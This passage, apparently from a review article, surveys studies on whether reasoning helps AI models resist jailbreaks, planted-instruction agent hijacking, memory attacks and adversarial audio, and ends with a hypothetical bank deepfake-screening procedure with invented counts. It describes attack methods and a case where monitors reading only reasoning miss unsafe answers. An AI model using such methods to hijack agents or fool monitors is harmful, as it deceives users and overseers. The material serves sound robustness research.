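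The reasoning model can also be the more robust of two separately released models. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) ran an automated multi-turn attack against two versions of Moonshot's text model Kimi K2. The attack succeeded on 97% of 100 harmful behaviours with the standard version and 42% with Kimi K2 Thinking, and the average number of turns it needed rose from 1.6 to 17.2. Differences in training may again account for some of this improvement.

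Results from image models differ on whether the reasoning predicts a harmful answer. Fang and colleagues found that 93.7% of unsafe answers followed unsafe reasoning. In one of the tests by Lou and colleagues, about 41% of R1-Onevision's unsafe answers and about two thirds of QVQ-Preview's followed reasoning that the judge rated safe. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed those answers.

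### Thinking on and off in the same model

By 2026, many models let users turn thinking on or off, so testers could compare the two modes with the same weights. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) made this comparison on Qwen-Flash, a text model acting as an agent in four simulated settings. The attacker planted an instruction in material the agent had to read, either in ordinary words or in a format that imitated the chat's structure. The table shows attack success with thinking off and then on.

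| Setting | Ordinary words | Imitated chat structure |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 11.7% → 15.6% | 39.6% → 53.3% |
| Travel | 27.1% → 44.3% | 77.1% → 86.4% |
| Slack messages | 46.7% → 71.4% | 90.5% → 84.8% |
| Banking | 33.3% → 66.0% | 57.6% → 79.9% |

Attack success rose in seven of the eight comparisons. *Automating Agent Hijacking* suggests that thinking made the agent better at carrying out the planted task but no better at recognising the attack. This would match the early rise in OpenAI's multiplication test. The agent may have been just as likely to attempt the planted task with thinking off, but less able to complete it.

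This is the cleanest evidence so far that turning on reasoning can make a model more vulnerable, but it comes from one model, and the earlier tests of text models with harmful requests had mixed results.

Models can also be used to judge whether a prompt is an attack, a task that resembles deepfake detection because the output is a verdict. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compared Gemini, Claude and GPT models with and without thinking, and every one had a lower F1 score with thinking. The researchers allowed only a small amount of thinking and used the same decision threshold in both modes. If thinking shifted the scores the models gave prompts up or down, a new threshold might have recovered some of the loss.

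Even this switch doesn't isolate reasoning perfectly. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that models with thinking turned off still wrote longer answers than ordinary models and used some reflective phrases typical of reasoning. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), which used the switch on Qwen3-32B, notes that it also changes the output format, how tokens are allocated and when the model stops.

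The same study shows why a single round of testing isn't enough. In direct mode (thinking off) with one defence in place, an attack through the agent's memory succeeded in none of 40 runs in April 2026 but in all 40 in June, although the two set-ups seemed the same. In a further check in October, it succeeded in none of seven runs. A tester with only the June result would have drawn the wrong conclusion about direct mode.

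The kind of extra step a model takes may matter more than how much it writes. In *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the weights and 202 harmful requests fixed and varied what happened just before each request. Attacks on Qwen3-VL-235B succeeded 36.1% of the time when it answered directly, but 23.8% when it first used an image tool on a harmless puzzle. An earlier turn that contained only text made almost no difference. The success rate stayed low (25.7%) when the researchers replaced the tool's image with noise, so the benefit didn't depend on the image's content. The puzzle was unrelated to the harmful request, so this isn't evidence about reasoning over the request itself.

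### Whether reasoning helps the robust most

In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for some of these conflicts. They started from OpenAI's finding that extra reasoning cut attack success against its image model only from about 46% to 39% when pictures had disturbances tuned to fool another company's model. Their hypothesis, RICH, is that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble what the model saw in training. A model that can't make sense of a disturbed picture can't apply its instructions to it, however long it reasons.

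They tested this on 200 pictures of the same kind. Two of the models had undergone adversarial training, in which developers deliberately alter the training pictures. The table below shows accuracy without reasoning, then with it, and the last column shows the difference between clean and attacked accuracy.

| Model | Adversarial training | Clean | Attacked | Lost to the attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
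| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% | 31.5 → 37.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA | Light | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% | 5.5 → 5.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Heavy | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% | 0.0 → −0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (90B) | None | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% | 36.5 → 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | None | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% | 44.0 → 49.5 |

Reasoning improved accuracy on the attacked pictures by 9.5 and 11 points in the two hardened models, and by 0.5 to 6.5 points in the others. McDonald and colleagues count only the first two gains as significant. But the difference between LLaVA's gain of 6.5 points and FARE-LLaVA's 9.5 is only six pictures out of 200, which could easily be chance. The hardened models' gains on attacked pictures also match their gains on clean ones, so a simpler reading is that the attack hardly affected these models and reasoning helped as usual.

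The last column shows that, in all three models without adversarial training, the attack reduced accuracy more with reasoning than without it, even though reasoning mode was more accurate overall. The same results can therefore support both the claim that reasoning helps under attack and the claim that attacks do more damage with reasoning.

Other experiments support the hypothesis more directly. In one, the researchers had full access to each model and repeated a safety instruction up to five times in the prompt. This raised the average number of tuning steps an attack needed from 25 to 63 for the most hardened model, but only from 6 to 7 for unhardened LLaVA. Repeating an instruction may use more computation, but it isn't reasoning. The most relevant test used InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters. Thousands of tokens of reasoning gave it little extra robustness until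 the researchers hardened its image encoder, after which the same reasoning helped significantly. Only the encoder had changed, so it must have been limiting how much the reasoning helped.

RICH accounts for the contrast between OpenAI's text and image results. A planted instruction in plain English uses familiar words, so the model can recognise it and apply a rule about it. A tuned disturbance may garble the input before the model starts to reason. The hypothesis also fits the 2024 results if we consider only the strongest attack, which removed most of the apparent protection from models without adversarial training.

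RICH doesn't explain every result. The leaks that Wu and colleagues found in visible reasoning are a different kind of failure, as McDonald and colleagues acknowledge. Comparisons between reasoning models and their base models mostly reflect training. RICH also requires a clear instruction that the model can apply, and harmful requests often lack one. Qwen-Flash is the hardest case for RICH to explain, because the planted instructions were in ordinary words and thinking still made them more successful, even in the setting where direct mode had resisted best. Explaining this by saying that Qwen-Flash wasn't robust enough to begin with would make RICH fit any result. A study that tests RICH has to measure robustness in direct mode first, then use it to predict the effect of reasoning.

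### What should carry over to audio

The loss of refusals during reasoning training is among the findings most likely to carry over to audio models, because it concerns the language model, which they also contain. *Rebellion* reports the same pattern in Qwen2-Audio when its reasoning training included no safety examples. Attacks that stop the reasoning should also carry over, at least for an attacker with access to the model's internals. The size of either effect will depend on the model and its training, so a figure such as 31 points does not predict the effect in an audio model.

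The argument about long traces applies to any model that writes text. It matters much more for a voice assistant that holds private information than for a deepfake detector whose trace only describes a voice.

OpenAI's gains against planted instructions are less certain to carry over to audio. Zaremba and colleagues state that a model must be able to divide its input into parts, and many of their tests marked where the untrusted text began and ended. A recording has no such marks. If a second voice interrupts the user, the model has to work out who is speaking before it can apply a rule about whom to obey. Longer reasoning may help only if the model can tell the voices apart.

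Deepfake detection is even less like the tasks on which reasoning helped. A detector has no rule like "ignore the marked block" to check its verdict against, and its evidence can be a faint distortion that never reaches the language model. Under RICH, reasoning should help little when rain or echo is unlike anything in the detector's training. RICH wouldn't predict that reasoning makes detectors less accurate on clean audio, as several were, and their training is a more likely cause. Repeating the InternVL experiment with an audio encoder would test RICH's prediction directly, by attacking the model with and without reasoning, both before and after hardening only the encoder. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

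## When an audio model should reason, and how to make it safer

Someone deploying an audio model can have it answer directly, reason about every input, or reason about only some. For a deepfake detector that must handle noise and echo, the evidence favours direct answers. The case for reasoning is stronger when a question takes several steps or when only part of a recording is fake.

### Answering directly

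The main reason to use direct mode is acoustic attacks, which succeeded more often with reasoning in all five detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested. Three of the five also recognised real speech less well with reasoning, even without an attack. Loaded questions are another reason. Seth and colleagues found that a step-by-step prompt made Qwen2.5-Omni more likely to accept sounds that weren't there.

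Direct answers also make false alarms easier to control. Xiao and Dang turn their detector's one-step answer into a score by comparing the probabilities of two possible answers:

$$s = \log p(\text{spoof}) - \log p(\text{genuine})$$

Raising the threshold on *s* gives fewer false alarms but more missed fakes, so an operator can choose the balance. A written trace can make this harder, because it may determine the verdict in advance and push the score to one extreme. Dvirniak, Kushnir and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Robust Speech Deepfake Detection via Human-Inspired Reasoning* that their detector's decisions depended so strongly on the trace that the equal error rate, which requires a movable threshold, was not a useful measure.

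Direct mode is fast because the model writes only a few words. Its main drawback is that its decisions are hard to audit, since a customer who disputes a blocked call can get a score but no reasons.

### Reasoning about every input

Partly fake recordings are the best case for reasoning in deepfake detection. A scammer might replace one word in a genuine recording, such as the amount in a payment instruction. On PartialEdit, a set of edited recordings, Xiao and Dang's detector caught 78.4% of the fakes when it answered in one step and 99.6% when it reasoned first. When it reasons, the detector has to state where any synthetic speech begins and ends, which may keep it from missing a single fake word in an otherwise genuine recording.

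The training data may explain part of this gain. Xiao and Dang used partly fake recordings, including some from PartialEdit's training set, to train the detector to write its reasons. A one-step detector trained on the same partial fakes might close some of the gap.

Reasoning also suits questions that take several steps, such as arithmetic problems read aloud, but it delays the answer. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the average trace for fake clips was 345 tokens, which takes about 7 seconds at an assumed 50 tokens a second. Step-Audio-R1 produced 2,300 to 2,800 tokens per answer late in its training, which would take about 50 seconds at the same speed.

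A model can hide some of this delay by reasoning while the user is still speaking. A real-time version of Step-Audio-R1 reasons while it listens and while it speaks, and starts its reply after 0.92 seconds. But *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a model that reasons while listening works from incomplete information, and that a short question may leave it too little time to reason. An attacker might exploit the incomplete information by planting a false premise early in the recording.

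When a model reasons in text, an auditor has specific claims to check, although a convincing trace is weak evidence that the verdict is right. Systems that reason in hidden vectors, as in *Continuous Audio Thinking for Large Audio Language Models*, don't give the auditor these claims.

### Reasoning about some inputs

Reasoning only when a question needs it would save time, but it is hard to teach a model to recognize those questions. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-AutoThink*, told Qwen2.5-Omni to answer easy audio questions directly and reason about hard ones, but it wrote out its reasoning for only about 1% of the questions in each group. Fine-tuning on examples of both kinds, and ordinary reinforcement learning, produced models that never reasoned.

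Their solution makes the model try each training question equally often in both modes. A correct answer earns 2 points without reasoning and 1 point with it, while a wrong answer earns −1 without reasoning and 0 with it. If the model is right with probability *p* when it answers directly and *q* when it reasons, the expected rewards are

$$\text{direct: } 2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{reasoning: } q$$

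Direct answers therefore earn a higher average reward whenever *p* is above (1 + *q*)/3. Even if reasoning were always right, the model would learn to skip it on questions it gets right 70% of the time without reasoning. That may be sensible for a music app, but a fraud detector would need a much larger penalty for wrong direct answers.

Question difficulty is also an uncertain guide to when reasoning helps. In *Think Smart, Not Hard*, Sheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared two groups of Qwen2-Audio models, one fine-tuned to answer directly and the other trained to reason through reinforcement learning. The reasoning models averaged 3.7 points lower on easy questions, 4.7 higher on medium ones and 1.4 higher on hard ones, though the groups also differed in training method. *Learning When to Think While Listening in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study that instead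 found reasoning helped on easy and medium questions but could hurt on hard ones.

These experiments used clean audio. If a model chooses for itself whether to reason, an attacker can try to influence that choice. A disturbance that makes a suspicious clip look easy could make the model skip reasoning when it would have helped. An operator can avoid this by choosing the mode for each task in advance, for example reasoning for spoken arithmetic and direct answers for judging whether a clip is real or fake.

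### Teaching a model to reason about sound

Researchers have tried several ways to tie a model's reasoning to the recording. They tested the four methods below on clean audio or on fakes from unfamiliar synthesisers, but not on deliberately altered audio, so better accuracy doesn't show that any of them resists attack. Huang and colleagues, however, tested their noise-robust reasoning training against tuned noise.

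Step-Audio-R1, a model with 32 billion parameters, first learns to reason about text problems. The StepFun-Audio Team then repeats a loop designed to move its reasoning from transcripts to sound:

1. The team selects questions that require listening, such as questions about timbre, pitch or rhythm.
2. The current model writes several reasoning traces and answers for each question.
3. A filter keeps the traces that mention acoustic features, follow logically and reach the right answer.
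4. The team fine-tunes the model on those traces, mixed with text problems so that it keeps its earlier skills.
5. Reinforcement learning on audio and text questions improves the model further, and the loop starts again.

The reinforcement learning used only 5,000 questions, 3,000 of them spoken. The team chose questions that the model answered correctly in three to six of eight attempts. Training on questions it always failed worked badly, partly because some could not be answered from the audio, such as those asking for a car's brand from its engine noise. Expanding the audio set to 200,000 unfiltered questions did not improve results.

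According to the *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report*, the model averaged 83.6% on five tests, compared with 68.3% for its predecessor, Step-Audio 2. The improvement came from the four speech tests, especially a set of spoken logic problems where the score rose from 59.1% to 98.7%. On MMAU, which also covers music and other sounds, the score fell from 78.0% to 77.7%. The method therefore seems to have improved the model's reasoning about what people say more than its perception of sound.

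The filter requires a trace to mention acoustic features, but the technical report describes no check that those features are in the recording. In one published trace, the model writes "taps foot", which it cannot do, before estimating a song's tempo. A detector trained this way could learn to mention breathing and pitch without describing them correctly.

The *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the team's next model, which was also trained with rewards based on human preferences because rewards for correct answers had made conversations terse and mechanical. It averaged 78.0% on eight tests, compared with 72.5% for Step-Audio-R1, but more natural conversation does not necessarily make a model harder to fool.

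### Rewarding the reasoning itself

Fan, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*, introduced CESAR, which rewards features of the reasoning as well as the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni on questions about everyday sounds, with several wordings of each. The model writes eight responses to a question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward is

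$$R = 5R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{consistency}} + R_{\text{keywords}} + \left(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{256}\right)$$

The consistency reward measures how many words the reasoning trace shares with the answer and the question. The keyword reward favours structured arguments, logical connectives and acoustic terms. The last part of the reward favours short traces. Cutting a trace from 200 tokens to 40 adds 0.625 points, compared with 5 for a correct answer.

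The table shows accuracy on 1,000 MMAU questions. Ke-Omni-R is an earlier model whose training rewarded only the answer and the format.

| Model | Direct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, before training | 68.6% | 65.2% |
| Ke-Omni-R | 74.5% | 74.6% |
| CESAR without the length reward | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| CESAR | 73.7% | 77.1% |

Reasoning lowered the original model's score and raised CESAR's by 3.4 points. Part of CESAR's gain arose because the full method scored worse when answering directly. Its score with reasoning was 2.1 points, or 21 questions, above the best direct result in the table.

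Fan and colleagues tested reasoning limits from 0 to 250 tokens, in steps of 25, to find the best length. CESAR did best with traces of about 35 to 40 tokens, a small fraction of what Step-Audio-R1 generates. They chose the best length using the same questions they used to report the score, which slightly inflates it. A deployer should choose the length on separate clips, including attacked ones, since noise could change which length works best.

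CESAR's rewards could also cause problems in a deepfake detector. "The voice is fake because it sounds fake" shares many words with its answer but contains no evidence. When an attack produces a wrong verdict, a detector trained for consistency may also write reasons that support it, removing the contradictions that might have alerted a reviewer. MPAR², the remedy for audio perception decay, instead scores the reasoning against a written description of the recording, which comes closer to checking whether the reasoning is true.

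### Putting measurements in the prompt

A program can measure pitch or pauses more reliably than a language model can describe them. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Language Model for Deepfake Detection Grounded in Acoustic Chain-of-Thought*, built a detector, CoLMbo-DF, around this idea. It receives a genuine reference recording, an unknown recording, and text listing measurements of both. It then writes a comparison of the two recordings and labels the unknown one.

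The training pairs came from ASVspoof 2019 and from fakes made with two newer synthesisers. The researchers generated roughly 20,000 clips with each synthesiser and filtered them down to about 10,000 high-quality fakes. They then gave a text model the measurements and the correct label, and told it to write the example reasoning as if it didn't know the label. This risks teaching the detector to justify a known answer.

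CoLMbo-DF, which uses a language model of only 1 billion parameters, reached 98.4% accuracy on ASVspoof with full reasoning and 98.7% with a short summary, up from 64.9% without reasoning. The version without reasoning is labeled "zero-shot", so it may not have had the same training, and the gain can't be credited to reasoning alone. When the researchers retrained the short-summary version without the measurements, it gave every recording the same label.

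Accuracy fell to about 50% on the newer synthesisers, no better than guessing, but rose to 95.1% after Chen and colleagues added examples from them to the training data. Another version, trained on only six older kinds of fake, caught between 22% and 40% of fakes from three unfamiliar voice-conversion methods. Even with measurements, the model therefore still needs recent fakes in its training data.

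Wan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni measurements of audio features without further training. Its equal error rate fell from 36.3% to 24.5% on ASVspoof 2019, but only from 36.4% to 33.5% on speech sent over phone and internet lines. A simple tool that used the measurements without a language model did better on the first set (17.7%) and worse on the second (41.6%). Letting the model choose which features to measure was worse than a fixed procedure on both sets.

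A bank's calls resemble the second set, where the measurements helped least. The measurements also give an attacker another target. Rain changes the measured silence and high-frequency energy, and an attacker who knows the features can compute them and adjust a cloned voice until they look normal. When Wan and colleagues swapped measurements between recordings, errors rose sharply, so false measurements can mislead a detector that relies on them.

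### Learning from human reasons

Dvirniak and colleagues instead asked 37 people to judge English and Russian clips and explain their verdicts in comments, which averaged 12 words. After removing wrong verdicts and unreliable annotators, the researchers had 124,410 annotations of 41,414 clips. A text model rewrote these as reasoning traces, which the researchers used to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter version of SALMONN.

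They also added noise, gaps and volume changes to recordings and trained the model to mention them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, 70% of the reward depended on the verdict, 20% on the format and 10% on another model's score for the reasoning.

The test used 20,000 clips from ASVspoof 5, whose fakes come from synthesisers that don't appear in its training set. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of real clips and the share of fake clips that a detector labels correctly.

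| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Conventional detector | 81.3% to 84.0% |
| SALMONN trained on labels only | 83.8% to 89.3% |
| SALMONN trained on human-style reasons | 86.7% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 89.6% |

The best reasoning version beat the best label-only version by 0.3 points, which is too little to show that reasoning helps, especially since the label-only versions had no reinforcement learning. But the result suggests that a detector can give reasons without losing accuracy.

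The researchers report that the model often described fakes from modern, high-quality synthesisers as genuine speech. Reasons given by people may contribute to this, because people can explain only what they hear. Dvirniak and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 1,200 listeners identified deepfakes with 73% accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues also found that 100 AI-written examples were a better starting point for training than 100 human-labelled ones, although both sets were small.

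Training a detector to name added noise might help it avoid treating the noise as a sign that the audio is synthetic. This training made the detector's reasoning more varied but did not significantly improve its verdicts.

### An example: screening calls to a bank

Suppose a bank wants to detect cloned voices on its phone line and has a detector that can run with or without reasoning. The following procedure is a suggestion that no published study appears to have tested, and all the counts are invented.

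The bank first collects 1,000 genuine calls, with the usual street noise and bad connections, and makes 1,000 cloned calls using several recent synthesisers. It adds rain and echo to some of the clones and rewords others, searching separately for changes that fool each mode. It then runs every recording through both modes.

| | Both modes: fake | Only direct: fake | Only reasoning: fake | Both modes: real |
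|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 genuine calls | 20 | 10 | 60 | 910 |
| 1,000 attacked clones | 700 | 100 | 80 | 120 |

Direct mode catches 800 clones and wrongly flags 30 genuine calls, while reasoning mode catches 780 and wrongly flags 80. Accuracy under attack is therefore 88.5% for direct mode and 85.0% for reasoning mode. McNemar's test finds no significant difference on the clones, where 100 were caught only by direct mode and 80 only by reasoning mode. But reasoning mode clearly produces more false alarms, with 60 genuine calls flagged only by reasoning mode and 10 only by direct mode. If the bank can run only one mode, it should choose direct.

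Running both modes could still help, because reasoning catches 80 clones that direct mode misses. When both modes label a call fake, the bank blocks the transaction until the customer proves their identity. When they disagree, a member of staff takes over and should call the customer back on the number on file, since listening alone is unreliable. If these checks always give the right answer, the bank stops 880 of the 1,000 clones.

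Most real calls are genuine, so most of the disagreements staff handle would be too. On a day with 10,000 genuine calls and 10 attacked clones, staff would handle about 700 disagreements, of which about two would be clones. Compared with using direct mode alone, adding the second mode would stop about one more clone a day but mean checking about 600 more genuine customers. That may be worthwhile for large transfers but not for balance enquiries.

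The bank should also test direct mode alone at the same number of false alarms. Together, the two modes flag 90 of the 1,000 genuine calls. If direct mode catches at least 880 attacked clones when its threshold is lowered until it also flags 90 genuine calls, reasoning adds only delay, and the bank should switch it off. However well the traces read, the bank should also switch reasoning off if a conventional detector gives a better second opinion or if customers hang up while the model is writing.

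The 120 clones that fool both modes are the most serious problem. If the modes' mistakes were independent, only about 44 clones would fool both (20% × 22% × 1,000). The modes share an encoder and most or all of their weights, so their mistakes are likely to overlap. An attacker can increase the overlap by searching for a rewording or disturbance that makes both modes answer "real". The bank should build such an attack and count how many clones fool both modes. If the number rises from 120 to 400, agreement between the modes is poor evidence that a caller is genuine, and a large transfer should require a callback regardless of the detector's result.

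A classifier that looks for signs of attack in the reasoning traces could provide another warning, but it would need its own test on the bank's calls. The bank should repeat the whole comparison whenever it retrains the detector or a new synthesiser becomes popular. It should also hide the traces from callers, who could use them to improve the next clone.
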